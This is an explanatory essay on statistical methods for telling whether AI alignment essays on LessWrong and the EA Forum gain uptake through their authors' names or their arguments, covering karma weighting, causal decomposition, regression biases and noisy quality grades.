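# How to separate the effect of an author's name from the effect of the argument in AI alignment writing

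## What exactly is being separated when we ask whether the author or the argument carried a text?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. Much of the field's thinking appears in essays on discussion sites and in papers on arXiv, where researchers post manuscripts without waiting for peer review. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest of these sites, LessWrong, in 2009 as a community blog about human rationality. Because Yudkowsky was also writing about the dangers of AI, it drew readers interested in both. The team that runs LessWrong later built the Alignment Forum, a narrower site for technical researchers. Its posts also appear automatically on LessWrong, where non-members take part, according to the forum's launch announcement. Another site, the EA Forum, belongs to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence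 and reason to do the most good.

Some AI alignment essays have changed what researchers believe and work on. Well-known members of the community wrote many of them, so it is unclear whether they spread because the argument was good or because readers gave them time and credit for the author's name. Both can be true of one essay, and then the question is how much of its uptake each accounts for. Uptake covers what readers do with an essay after publication, whether they open it, vote for it, cite it, believe it or act on it.

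### How karma works

Karma, the net score of readers' votes on a post, is the easiest kind of uptake to count. In its FAQ, LessWrong asks members to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of, so a vote is only a loose sign of belief. Comments have a separate agree/disagree vote, which doesn't affect karma or sorting on the EA Forum.

A vote's weight depends on the voter's own karma. According to LessWrong's *vote strength* page, a normal vote counts for 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma. A strong vote counts for 1 point from a beginner, 6 from a member with 1,000 karma, 10 from one with 25,000, and a maximum of 16 from one with 500,000. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page gives the same scale. A post with 70 karma may therefore have seven strong votes from members with 25,000 karma each, or seventy votes from newcomers. Authors also strong-upvote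 their own posts by default, as a commenter on the LessWrong page notes, so a post by a member with 25,000 karma starts at 10 points and a beginner's starts at 1.

Members disagree about whether weighting votes by karma is wise. Howard (2025) put the question to the EA Forum in *Poll*, worrying that members with popular views gain voting power and then use it to make those views more popular. Defenders replied that high-karma members judge posts better and that the weights keep moderation manageable.

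Karma complicates measurement because it is a cause of readers' attention as well as a result of it. LessWrong sorts recent posts by a mix of recency and karma, so early votes keep a post visible for longer, which brings it more votes. Members can also subscribe to an author. Moderators "curate" about three posts a week and email them to a list that had over 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, more than half of whom typically open the email. An author's name can help a post at each of these points, and for curation it need only influence a few moderators.

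### The same text under another name

Suppose the same essay could be published to the same readers under author A's name, under B's name, and with no name, with nothing else changed. Each version would receive some amount of karma. Statisticians call these amounts potential outcomes and define a causal effect as the difference between two of them. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2019) uses a table of imaginary students to illustrate the standard warning that nobody observes both potential outcomes for the same individual. If an essay was published under A's name, we can't observe how much karma it would have received under B's, so every design for studying author effects is a way of finding a substitute for that missing number.

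Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Association between author metadata and acceptance*, define the problem for a machine learning conference. Their unit of analysis is one paper paired with one area chair, who makes the final decision on it. The treatment is the chair's perception of who wrote the paper, and it begins only after the reviewers have submitted their ratings. Everything the chair has received by then counts as content. A forum post has no such dividing point because its title and byline appear together in a list, so the name affects both the decision to click and the decision to vote.

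This is why a definition for forums has to include the readership. Write K(t, n, r) for the karma that text t would collect with name n on it and readership r. The content effect is the karma the text would collect from the same readers if they did not know who wrote it, or K(t, none, r). The author effect is the karma that comes from who readers know or believe the author to be. It works through judgement, when the name changes what readers think of the text, and through reach, when the name changes how many people open it and which people do. Which people open it matters on a site with weighted votes, where a name that attracts seven veterans may bring as much karma as one that attracts seventy beginners.

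### Judging, opening and standing

The phrase "the effect of the author's name" fits at least three experiments, and they need not agree.

An experimenter could find people who already have the essay open and show the name to a random half of them. Everyone is already reading, so any difference in votes between the halves is an effect on judgement alone. *Uncovering Latent Biases in Text* (2020), a study of peer review, estimates a related effect from existing reviews at the International Conference on Learning Representations. It defines bias as the disparity between groups of authors that revealing their identities causes in the text of reviews. Because nobody showed or hid the names at random, the estimate depends on an assumption about how the reviews would otherwise have differed.

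To measure reach, a forum could instead list the same title for every member, show the name to only some of them, and count the clicks from each group. The name could have a large effect on reach and none on judgement if people click because of it but vote as they would have without it. The name could also increase one kind of uptake while reducing another. In the replies to Howard, the alignment researcher Neel Nanda argued that posts change a community's direction by being well reasoned, persuasive and seen, and that visibility does not help a flawed post and may set readers more firmly against it.

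Another possibility is to keep the name on the essay while the author's standing changes, say through a prize or a scandal after publication. Such a status shock changes only the author's reputation, meaning what readers believe about the author before reading, and leaves the text the same. Its effect can differ from that of showing or hiding the name, because readers use a name for more than judging the author's standing. Regular readers of LessWrong who see a familiar byline also recall the author's employer, the positions the author has defended, and perhaps earlier posts they need to make sense of the new one.

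Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, addresses the same problem in research on discrimination, where a name on a résumé may change several of an employer's perceptions at once. A researcher can hold the associated traits equal or let them vary with the category as they do in society. Both choices give a valid causal effect, but the two effects can differ sharply. Reanalysing a Spanish-language campaign experiment, Leavitt finds that Hispanic voters prefer a Hispanic candidate when the associated traits vary with ethnicity, but show no preference when those traits are equal. Much the same choice arises with authors' names. Replacing a famous researcher at an AI company with an unknown one at the same company keeps the affiliation fixed, while replacing them with an unknown student changes other traits too and will probably show a larger effect.

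The effect of a name also depends on what it is compared with. Huber and colleagues, in a field experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, gave over 3,300 researchers the same article with a prominent author, a less established one, or no name. Comparing a prominent name with no name is different from comparing it with an obscure one, because an obscure name may hurt a text in a way that anonymity would not. For a related reason, *Status drives how we cite* (2020) treats the average effect of status signals as a poor summary, because high status should raise readers' opinion of a work and low status should lower it, so the two partly cancel. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by testing whether the name changes any decision at all, not just whether the average effect is zero.

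### The causal paths

A skilled author writes better essays, and better essays earn more votes. Over the years, the same skill also earns the author a reputation. Whatever the quality of the next essay, that reputation leads more people to open it and may lead them to read it more generously. The votes it receives then add to the author's karma, which strengthens their reputation for the essay after that.

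Skill is a confounder because it influences both the supposed cause (reputation) and the outcome (votes). Anyone who simply compares the karma of famous and obscure authors will credit fame with votes that were due to good writing. Comparing essays of equal quality would solve this, but nobody has a direct measure of quality.

Reach is a mediator, meaning that it lies on the path from reputation to votes and carries part of the effect. An analyst should adjust for a confounder, but adjusting for a mediator removes the part of the effect that passes through it. In *[Meta] anonymous merit or public status*, a LessWrong thread about how far old reputation drives votes on new posts, one commenter recommended controlling for the number of views. That suits an analyst who wants to know only how the name affects judgement, not the whole author effect. Even then the control is imperfect, because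 a topic in the news may raise both the number of views and the share of viewers who vote, giving views and votes a common cause unrelated to the author.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the distinction between direct and mediated effects with sex discrimination in hiring. An applicant's sex may affect hiring directly, and also through qualifications, if men and women have had different chances to acquire them. Courts are concerned with the direct effect, which depends on whether the employer would have acted the same way had the applicant been of another sex and everything else been equal. An author's name can have a similar indirect effect on an essay's reception. An established author can get a dozen experts to comment on a draft, which improves it. By the definitions above, that improvement belongs to content, since it would survive the removal of the name.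 Someone studying how fame helps a person's ideas succeed might well want to count it as an effect of the name.

### Splitting a gap of 80 points

Suppose author A's posts average 120 karma and author B's average 40. Suppose we also knew how much karma both sets of posts would get with equal readerships, first without names and then with names.

| Condition | A | B | Gap | Added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
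| No names, equal reach | 70 | 45 | 25 | 25 (content) |
| Names, equal reach | 90 | 43 | 47 | 22 (judgement) |
| Names, actual reach | 120 | 40 | 80 | 33 (reach) |

So 25 of the 80 points come from content, 22 from how readers judge the names and 33 from reach. B's name lowers its karma by 2 points, and its small readership lowers it by another 3. Without names and with equal readerships, B would be much closer to A than it is on the actual site, where it has a third of A's karma.

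The split in the table depends on the order of the steps. The table adds the names first and the actual readerships afterwards. Reversing the order requires knowing what the unnamed posts would score with each author's actual readership. Suppose readership works as a multiplier, so that A's adds a third to any score (90 to 120) and B's takes off about 7% (43 to 40). The unnamed posts would then score 93 and 42, a gap of 51. In this order, reach accounts for 26 points and judgement for 29, so judgement now has the larger effect even though readers behave exactly as before.

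The figure for content can vary even more. If name and readership both act as multipliers, A's name and readership together turn 70 points into 120, and they would turn the 45 points of B's posts into 77. A's posts therefore beat B's by 43 points in A's position, but in B's position they would get 62 points and beat B's by only 22. Someone who wants to report that the argument explains most of the gap can cite 43 of the 80 points, and someone who wants to report the opposite can cite 22. Economists face the same problem with a standard method for explaining gaps between two groups, and *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) shows that the choice of reference group in that method can reverse the conclusion.

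One fix is to calculate the effects in every order and average them, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains that the averaged effects still add up to the full gap and no longer depend on any one order. With the content figure left at 25, the averages are 25 for judgement and 30 for reach. But averaging hides how much the results differed between the two orders. In bad cases, an effect is positive in one order and negative in the other.

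It may be more honest to leave the joint part undivided. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) compares it to instant coffee, which requires both powder and water, so crediting the pleasure to whichever went in last is arbitrary. With the joint part left undivided, the invented gap consists of 25 points for content, 22 for the names at equal reach, 26 for reach without names, and 7 that arise only when a favoured name is combined with a large readership. Nguyen and colleagues similarly see no defect in a mediated effect having two possible splits. The question "how much went through each path?" assumes that the paths do not interact, and often they do.

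### When the name is evidence

Nothing so far shows that readers made a mistake over the 55 points that came from names and reach. An author's track record is evidence about whether a new claim is sound. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of the claims in A's posts turn out to be sound, compared with 30% in posts by strangers. A reader skims an essay and finds no flaw, but skimming is a weak test that 90% of sound arguments and 30% of flawed ones pass. By Bayes' rule, the reader should give the claim an 82% chance of being sound if A wrote the essay and 56% if a stranger wrote the identical text. If the reader instead spends a week on the essay, and 99% of sound arguments but only 1% of flawed ones pass that test, the figures become 99% and 98%. The name adds 26 percentage points for the skimmer and less than 2 for the careful reader.

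So the case for relying on reputation is strongest where arguments are hard to check, as they often are in alignment essays. Many of these essays concern AI systems that do not exist yet, or rest on a feel for which considerations matter. A veteran is also more likely than a newcomer to know of counterevidence that the essay leaves out, which readers cannot discover by rereading it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's earliest and most prolific contributors, writes that even the smartest people he knows decline to take certain arguments seriously, including the simulation argument, although he has never heard a coherent case against them. He thinks this is commendable. If failing to refute an argument is a poor reason to believe it, readers need some other filter, and the author's record is an obvious candidate.

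The first argument against letting an author's name count is fairness. Chen and colleagues choose their test partly because it expresses the ideal that changing the name on a paper should not change any decision. Similarly, under the EA Forum's voting guidelines, which a member quotes in the replies to Howard, members should judge each post on its own merits, and liking the poster is an example of a bad reason to upvote.

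A more damaging objection is that reputation on these sites may not reflect being right. Arepo (2022) complained in *Revisiting the karma system* about the concentration of voting power. Stefan Schubert answered that vote weights should differ even more, because the opinions of the best-informed users are the most informative. Guy Raveh replied that long activity on the forum might show that someone knows what other members think, but is a bad proxy for knowing about reality. Michael St. Jules, who had written the fifth-most comments on the site, attributed high karma rankings mainly to volume.

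Feedback makes this worse. If readers upvote a post partly for its author, and later readers take the resulting karma as a sign of quality, the same reputation is counted twice. Knight Lee, another commenter under Howard's poll, imagined two factions of 67 and 33 members who always upvote their own side. The larger one starts with twice the votes. If voting power grew in proportion to karma, its comments would have four times the karma of the smaller faction's, then eight, then sixteen. Voting power actually rises much less steeply with karma, so the effect is much weaker, but it still widens the larger faction's lead.

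The defence works well for a person with an hour to spare who is choosing what to read. Having liked someone's earlier posts is a decent reason to open the next one, according to the LessWrong thread on merit and status, whose author also suggested hiding bylines for some weeks. The defence works badly when a community treats a post's karma as a judgement of its argument. It also needs figures like the 60% and 30% in the example, which can only come from claims already shown to be true or false. Many of the large claims in alignment writing have not been settled yet, and readers mostly know A as someone whose earlier posts were popular. Past karma can stand in for a record of being right only if the earlier votes depended more on the content than on the name.

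## What does a regression of karma on author identity measure?

The cheapest way to look for an author effect is to download a forum's posts and compare the karma of different authors, adjusting for whatever else is on record. The basic model is:

log(karma) = author constant + b × reputation at posting + topic + month + error

Karma is distributed very unevenly across posts, so the model uses its logarithm. On a log scale, going from 10 points to 20 counts as much as going from 100 to 200. Scores of zero or below have no logarithm, so the analyst must either add a constant to every score or drop those posts, which are the ones readers liked least.

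The author constant, also called an author fixed effect, is a number for each author that raises or lowers the predicted log karma of all their posts by the same amount. Reputation at posting could be the author's total karma on the day the post appeared, also in logs. If b were 0.2, doubling an author's karma would go with about 15% more karma on the next post. The topic and month terms adjust for topics and months that get more karma regardless of who is writing. The error term covers everything else, including luck.

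Nobody seems to have published such a karma regression, with a constant for each author, using LessWrong or Alignment Forum posts. Several people have tried parts of it, there and elsewhere.

### What the author constant contains

In a regression of log karma on author identity, each author's constant measures the average combined effect of everything that stays with that author, including skill, typical reputation over the period, subscribers and favourite subjects. If these constants alone accounted for half the variance, we couldn't conclude that half of a post's success depends on prestige. An analyst could find the same 50% on a forum that hides all names, where some members write better than others, and on a forum where everyone writes equally well and readers vote for the names they like.

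Topic terms remove only part of the last of these, because any workable set of categories is coarse. *ea forum cards*, which profiles the 30 EA Forum authors with the most karma, suggests how many other traits there are. It used GPT-5.5 to score up to ten posts by each author on 41 dimensions, including cause area, tone, stance and quality. If an author's posts are consistent on any dimension that readers care about, the author's constant includes the effect of that dimension as well as the effect of prestige.

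Fitting a separate constant for each author also inflates the percentage. If karma were assigned at random to 1,000 posts by 400 authors, the author constants would still "explain" about 40% of the variance, because an author with one post gets a constant that fits that post perfectly. Adjusted R² corrects for this, but it can't separate skill from prestige.

Using a constant for each author also assumes that a given change to a text has the same proportional effect whoever wrote it. But *Should you write longer comments?*, an older analysis of LessWrong comments, found that average upvotes rose almost in proportion to a comment's length for Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, and only slightly for the ten most active recent contributors. Readers may have more patience with a long comment from a famous author, or these two may write at length only when they have a lot to say, and the regression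 would give the same result in either case.

### What is left for b

Once the regression includes a constant for each author, the estimate of b comes only from comparing posts that the same author wrote at different levels of reputation. This removes the effect of stable differences in skill between authors, which is the main reason to include the constants.

Skill isn't stable, though. Suppose an author averages 30 karma per post when their total is 1,000, and 60 per post when it is 10,000. The model gives b = 0.30. If better writing alone would have raised the average from 30 to 45, then 0.18 comes from skill and about 0.12 from the name. We can't work out this split from the voting data, because people who keep writing tend to improve while they gain followers. They also learn what the site's readers like and get to know people who will comment on their drafts.

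The estimate also comes mostly from authors whose reputations grew during the period the data cover. Authors with a single post contribute nothing to it, and those who were already famous when the data begin contribute little, because going from 150,000 karma to 160,000 hardly changes the logarithm. Authors whose early posts did poorly may have left before they could be included. Even a perfect estimate of b would therefore measure the effect of gaining some reputation, for people who gained it. It would not measure the whole difference between K(t, A, r), the karma of a text under A's name, and K(t, none, r), its karma without a name, because any effect A's name already had at the start is included in A's constant.

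### When reputation is the sum of past karma

The forum publishes each author's total karma, which makes it the obvious measure of reputation. Using it creates its own bias, because the total includes karma from the author's earlier posts, and post karma is the outcome of the regression.

Take a forum where reputation has no effect at all and each post earns 20 or 60 points on the toss of a coin. Every author writes two posts and starts with no karma. Four careers are equally common (in plain points, to keep the sums easy):

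| First post | Second post | Change in karma per post | Rise in reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 | 60 | +40 | 20 |
| 60 | 20 | −40 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

On average, authors whose reputation rose by 20 earned 20 more points of karma on their second post than on their first, while those whose reputation rose by 60 earned 20 fewer. With author constants and a term for each round of posts, the regression gives b = −1, as if each additional point of reputation lowered karma by one point. This happens because a lucky first post both raises the author's reputation and makes the next post look like a decline. The bias is closely related to what econometricians call Nickell bias. It shrinks as the number of posts per author grows, so it is worst for people who post a few times and leave.

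Dropping the author constants biases the estimate upward instead. Suppose one author always earns 30 points per post and another always earns 90, purely because the second writes better. After ten posts their totals are 300 and 900. On the eleventh, the second author earns 60 more points and has 600 more points of reputation, so a regression without constants gives b = 0.1, even though the whole difference comes from skill. An analyst who runs both versions may get a positive estimate without the constants and a negative one with them when the true effect of reputation is zero.

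A measure of reputation from outside the forum, such as citations or an employer, avoids this arithmetic but doesn't separate reputation from skill, because the two grow together.

### What else moves the votes

Vote weights also complicate the regression, because strong votes from high-karma users add more points. In May 2026, LessWrong's list of top users showed Yudkowsky first with 161,838 karma and the 22nd user with 28,636. Under the site's vote scale, at least 22 people could therefore each add ten or more points to a post with one strong vote. The extra weight is part of the author effect, through reach, if these users read a post because they know the author, but it is a confounder if they come for a technical subject that the author happens to cover. Counting votes instead of points would remove the weights but not the difference in who votes.

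Scores inflate as members accumulate karma and their votes get heavier, which Arepo warned strongly favours recent posts. The EA Forum's team admitted in *follow and filter topics and an update to the community* that it had not kept up with inflation. Its front page ranked posts about the community lower by subtracting a fixed amount of karma, which mattered less as scores rose, so the team switched to a percentage. Authors' total karma rises over the same years, so a regression without month terms would include the inflation in its estimate of reputation's effect.

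Month terms work properly only if the analyst records every post's karma at the same age, because old posts keep collecting votes. LessWrong encourages this. According to *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*, the team required its recommender to draw half of its suggestions from posts more than a year old, even though this reduced clicks. Month terms also don't adjust for events that affect some authors more than others. When a writing programme called Inkhaven filled LessWrong with new posts, a reader quoted in *metric haven quick stats on how inkhaven impacted lesswrong* considered unsubscribing from several participants. A month term adjusts for the general crowding, but not for readers tiring of particular people whose total karma rises with every post.

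Front-page placement is a mediator if moderators promote posts because of who wrote them, and a confounder if they promote posts because of their topics. A forum's rules could also create an author effect. For example, *1/9/2018 Update* (2018) describes a rough plan by LessWrong's team to eventually limit front-page posting to people with higher karma.

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), a study of which comments Reddit's AI answer service selects, gives some idea of how much visibility can matter. Selected comments came from users with roughly twice the karma of others in the same thread. Yet one standard deviation more karma raised the odds of selection by only 7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the positive part of the association came through the visibility that the comments already had. The service is an algorithm rather than a group of voters, so the figures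 don't carry over to LessWrong. An analyst of forum votes could still find a large karma gap between authors with little sign that anyone judged the name itself.

Early votes can attract later ones even without making a post more visible. TurnTrout's *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* cites a randomised trial on a social news site (Muchnik et al., 2013). A single upvote at the start made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average, while other users corrected an artificial downvote. Unlike that site, LessWrong shows highly rated posts to more people, which could make the effect stronger. A LessWrong team member noted in the replies that a post at −5 disappears by default even from the page that lists all posts.

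If this happens on LessWrong, a few votes from an author's friends in the first hour could grow into a sizeable gap. In the regression, the whole gap would count as an effect of reputation, although most of the later voters may not have cared about the name. The effect of lucky early votes would also grow, and because the extra karma counts towards the author's total, the bias from past karma would get worse.

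Some voting habits work in the opposite direction. A commenter on *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018) described voting a comment up or down to bring it to the score they thought it deserved, which would cancel a head start. The team member who mentioned the −5 threshold strong-upvotes posts that have been unlucky early on, and often withdraws the vote once others have voted. It would take an experiment to find out how these tendencies balance, and one LessWrong member tried a small one.

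### The first-comment experiment

In February 2012, a LessWrong member called Grognor remarked in a chat that a suspicious number of the site's top posts had first comments beginning with "upvoted". Someone else objected that a post people want to upvote will also prompt them to say so. In *LW anchoring experiment*, gwern (2013) tested whether such comments affect karma by tossing a coin after publishing each new post. On heads, gwern used a second account to comment "Upvoted" with a stock reason such as "just enough math". On tails, the comment said "Downvoted" with a reason such as "not enough math". gwern reports casting no actual votes, although TurnTrout's summary says otherwise. Other frequent authors joined in, and gwern recorded each post's karma a month later.

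The experiment was meant to run for a year, but Gwern lost interest by September, some volunteers forgot to take part, and it ended with 17 posts. The nine with a "Downvoted" comment averaged 20.8 karma and the eight with an "Upvoted" comment averaged 44.0. Much of the gap comes from one post by Scott Alexander with 120 karma. Without it, the "Upvoted" average falls to 33.1.

gwern ran several tests, and they disagree. A rank test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the data, gives p = 0.11 with all the posts and 0.20 without Alexander's. A Poisson regression gives a p-value of about two in a million even without that post. But a Poisson model assumes that the variance of the scores equals their mean, and among the nine "Downvoted" posts the variance is about 137 and the mean about 21. Karma arrives in lumps, because one popular post attracts many votes, so the model greatly overstates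 how much 17 posts can show. The rank test is the one to believe.

Gwern argued that the result was still some evidence of an effect, since anchoring is usually subtle and such a small sample could reach significance only if the effect were enormous. That is fair, but it also means that any impressive-looking estimate from this sample will be exaggerated. The treatment was also odd. One reader, Vladimir_Nesov, found the one-line reasons so nonsensical that they hardly registered as praise or criticism. Readers voted the negative comments down to an average of about −6 and left the positive ones near zero, so the two kinds of comment were probably not equally visible.

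The experiment rules out very little, since its results are compatible both with no effect and with a first comment moving a post by 20 points. It also didn't vary the author's name, so it bears only on whether a small early advantage could grow. LessWrong could run a much larger version, perhaps as an A/B test, which shows different versions of a site to different users. But the team member in TurnTrout's thread reported spending hundreds of hours trying to run such tests and learning almost nothing useful.

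### Reddit threads

Jaech, Zayats and colleagues (2015), in *Talking to the crowd*, studied reputation on Reddit without estimating b. In threads from six subreddits, they checked whether the participant with the highest "k-index" had written the comment with the most karma. The k-index is modelled on the h-index for citations. Someone with a k-index of 20 has written 20 comments with at least 20 karma each, so a few popular comments aren't enough to produce a high score.

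The participant with the highest reputation rarely wrote the top comment. This happened in 0.3% of threads in the politics subreddit, 9.3% in AskScience, where people ask scientists questions, and 1.4% to 3.9% in the other four subreddits.

AskScience threads had 8.8 comments on average, so if everyone commented once and the winner were random, the most reputed participant would win about 11% of the time by chance. In politics, with 23.7 comments per thread, it would be about 4%. The most reputed participant won less often than this rough estimate of chance in four of the six subreddits, including AskScience. Jaech and colleagues attribute the higher figure in AskScience to the value its members place on expertise, but short threads could also produce it.

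Their other test supports them better. They tried to predict which of ten consecutive comments would end up with the most karma, and information about the commenter's authority helped most in AskScience. That information included not just past karma but also expertise labels that moderators had briefly checked and whether the commenter had started the thread. Timing and position in the discussion were useful almost everywhere. Predictions based only on those two identified the top comment 22% to 31% of the time, compared with 15% to 19% for random guessing.

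This may not apply well to alignment writing. Most Reddit users have pseudonyms that few readers recognise, whereas regular LessWrong readers recognise many of the names on posts. The comparison also largely misses the effect of a name on the decision to click, because people reading a thread have already opened it.

Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *The Language of Approval*, come closer to the regression above. They started from 11 million posts in 100 subreddits and modelled the chance that a post's score would be in the top quarter for its subreddit that month. Instead of author constants, they used the average score of the author's posts during a two-week period before the main data as a measure of reputation. They also controlled for the author's activity, the post's wording and the time of posting. Posts from accounts less than 90 days old had 6% lower odds of a high score,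 which would reduce a 25% chance to about 24%.

The figure is hard to interpret as a penalty for being unknown, because new members may also know less about what a subreddit likes, in ways that the measures of wording don't capture. Goyal and colleagues say that their method assumes there are no such unmeasured influences and that nobody can test this assumption. The figure could also be too small, because they included only authors who had already posted during the two-week period, which left out anyone posting on Reddit for the first time.

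### The same posts on two forums

Authors can publish a post on LessWrong and the EA Forum at once. Kniejski (2025), in *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma*, collected 189 such posts from March to September 2025, sorted them into six categories, and estimated how much LessWrong karma was associated with each point of EA Forum karma.

| Category | Posts | LessWrong karma per 100 on the EA Forum |
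|---|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 161 |
| AI safety: risks and hypotheticals | 71 | 151 |
| AI safety: practical (jobs, advice) | 31 | 97 |
| AI safety: facts and news | 32 | 81 |
| Cause prioritisation | 24 | 43 |
| Other causes, mostly animals and biosecurity | 11 | 35 |

Each post has the same text and byline on both sites, so neither can explain why it does better on one than on the other. Yet the ratio of a post's karma on one site to its karma on the other varies almost fivefold between categories. An author who writes about hypothetical AI risks will look much stronger on LessWrong than an equally able author who writes about animal welfare, and the gap would be narrower or reversed on the EA Forum. Three of the categories fall under AI safety, and if the regression had only one term for that topic, the differences between them would remain in the author constants.

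Kniejski reports that the model explains 59.4% of the variance, but this figure measures the improvement over guessing zero karma for every post, whereas an ordinary R² measures the improvement over guessing the average. Standard software makes this change for models without an intercept. Kniejski omitted the intercept on the assumption that a post with no karma on one site would get none on the other. Guessing zero is easy to beat when nearly all posts have positive karma. If the standard deviation of karma equalled its mean, guessing the mean for every post would score 50%, and the ordinary R² of Kniejski's model would be about 20%. Kniejski also cautions against relying on the figure and notes that a few outliers strongly influence the results. One announcement of a video series got 243 karma on the EA Forum and 54 on LessWrong.

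The analysis says nothing about the effect of a name, because it has no term for how well known each author is on each site. Adding one would be easy, since many people have far more karma on one forum than on the other:

log(LessWrong karma) − log(EA Forum karma) = topic + b × (log reputation on LessWrong − log reputation on the EA Forum) + error

The text is the same on both sides of the subtraction, so its general quality cancels out without being measured, but its fit with each audience does not. People who became well known on LessWrong probably did so by writing what its readers enjoy, and their next post will suit those readers too, whether or not those readers notice the author's name.

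## Can one control for the quality of the text itself?

None of the regressions so far includes a term for how good a post is, so they mix up skill with reputation. If an analyst could measure quality and add it to the model, b would come from comparing equally good posts by authors of different standing. The measure could come from human ratings, a language model's grades, or a numerical representation of the text, such as a count of each word. All three contain errors, and collecting more posts doesn't remove the bias those errors cause.

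### What a noisy grade leaves behind

Suppose again that reputation has no effect and that uptake depends only on quality and luck. The analyst can't observe quality, only a grade:

uptake = b × quality + luck

grade = quality + noise

Let r be the correlation between quality and reputation. Let k be the grade's reliability, meaning the share of the variance in grades that comes from true quality. If we measure quality and reputation in standard deviations, the covariance is br between uptake and reputation, b between uptake and grade, and r between grade and reputation. The variance of the grade is 1/k. The usual formula for a regression with two predictors then gives reputation a coefficient of

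(br/k − br) / (1/k − r²) = br(1 − k) / (1 − kr²)

The coefficient on reputation should be zero, but the formula gives zero only if the grade is perfect (k = 1) or reputation is unrelated to quality (r = 0). With b = 1, r = 0.5 and k = 0.5, the coefficient is about 0.29. Without a grade in the regression it would be 0.50, so a grade that is half signal removes less than half of the bias. If uptake is the natural log of karma, then even with the grade included, an author one standard deviation above average in reputation would appear to get 33% more karma than an average author because of their name.

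This happens because reputation predicts the part of an essay's quality that the grade missed. If a respected author and a beginner both get a 7, the respected author's essay is more likely to have deserved an 8. A larger sample only makes the false coefficient more statistically significant. *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (2025) describes such failures of standard adjustments as well understood in theory but too often ignored in practice.

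An analyst can estimate k by having two people grade each post independently, and then use k to remove the bias. The correction makes the result somewhat less precise. In the main design that *Double Machine Learning with Mismeasured High-Dimensional Controls* (2024) examines, having to estimate the noise increases the standard error by at most 27% for reliabilities between 0.5 and 0.9. The correction also assumes that the grading errors are unrelated to who wrote the text.

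If graders know the author, the bias can go the other way. Suppose each standard deviation of reputation adds 0.2 to uptake and also adds 0.2 to the grade, which is otherwise perfect. With b = 1, adjusting for the grade reduces the coefficient on reputation to zero, although the name still increases uptake. Grades that are both noisy and unblinded produce both biases, and the regression output doesn't show which is larger.

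### Reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference

Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020), in *An Open Review of OpenReview*, used reviewers' scores to control for a paper's quality. They predicted the area chairs' final decisions at the 2020 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) from each paper's average score, whether it came from a top-ten university, and the reputation of its last author, usually the senior one. They measured reputation as the log of the author's citations per paper (plus one, to allow for zeros).

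Among papers with equal scores, chairs accepted more of those by well-cited last authors (p = 0.023). Tran and colleagues estimate that, compared with a last author who has no citations, a typical last author has an advantage equal to 0.16 points of average score, and one who is two standard deviations above the mean has an advantage of 0.29 points. The difference between these two advantages, about 0.14 points, would raise a borderline paper's chance of acceptance from 50% to 58%.

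Reviewers disagree a lot, so their scores are a noisy control. Their agreement in 2020 was 39%, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. Tran and colleagues also say the variation between reviewers is only about 60% of the variation among papers, which would imply much better agreement. But they seem to have mistaken a mean square from the analysis of variance for the spread of paper quality. If each paper had three reviews, correcting this brings the implied agreement to about 40%, and the same correction matches their agreement statistic for the other three years they studied.

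Averaging several raters helps, but slowly. If one rater has a reliability of 0.40, then n independent raters have a combined reliability of 0.40n / (1 + 0.40(n − 1)). With b = 1 and r = 0.5 as before:

| Raters per text | Reliability of the average | False coefficient on reputation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

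For ICLR, the table overstates the problem, because the chair sees the scores. A chair who only averaged them would create no false coefficient on reputation, however noisy they were. The bias comes from whatever else the chair learns about a paper's quality from the reviewers' comments, the authors' replies or the paper itself. If last-author reputation and quality correlate at 0.4, then among papers with equal scores, one standard deviation of reputation would go with about 0.21 points of extra quality. The coefficient Tran and colleagues found amounts to 0.07 points per standard deviation, so chairs could produce it without looking at names if they noticed a third of the quality that the scores missed.

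The paper's other results are only partly consistent with a simple prestige effect. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell account for most of the advantage of top-ten universities. Google's papers had no advantage, and Microsoft's had a penalty of 0.50 points (p = 0.003). Papers from the three favoured universities did better by 0.67 points if they were on arXiv during the review, as we would expect if chairs recognised them. However, Tran and colleagues chose these universities after seeing their advantage, and authors choose which papers to post early.

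Curation is a similar second stage on LessWrong, and an analyst could check whether moderators favour well-known authors among posts with equal karma. But LessWrong voters see the byline, whereas ICLR reviewers are supposed to score papers without knowing the authors. Since the author's name can influence karma, adjusting for karma could hide part of the name's effect.

### Grades from a language model

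Finding thirty experts to grade each essay blind would be hard in a field as small as alignment, but a language model can grade thousands of posts cheaply. The member who made *ea forum cards* reports in *automated forum profiles beta* that the whole project cost $20. The project's 6,000-character limit probably introduced errors by cutting off many of the longer posts before the model graded them.

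Brooks, Botas and Gordon (2025) posted a more careful attempt on the EA Forum. Botas, who ran the grading, took every fourth post since the start of 2024, in chronological order. For each one, Botas gave a language model the text, a rubric and relevant context from earlier posts, and the model returned a score from 1 to 10. The rubric covered reasoning quality (how sound and complete the supporting arguments are), the quality of empirical evidence, the value of the information if accurate, how cooperative the post is towards its readers, and whether it has the right amount of detail. The model also combined these, at its discretion, into a separate score for overall epistemic quality. Botas left out accuracy because it is hard to measure.

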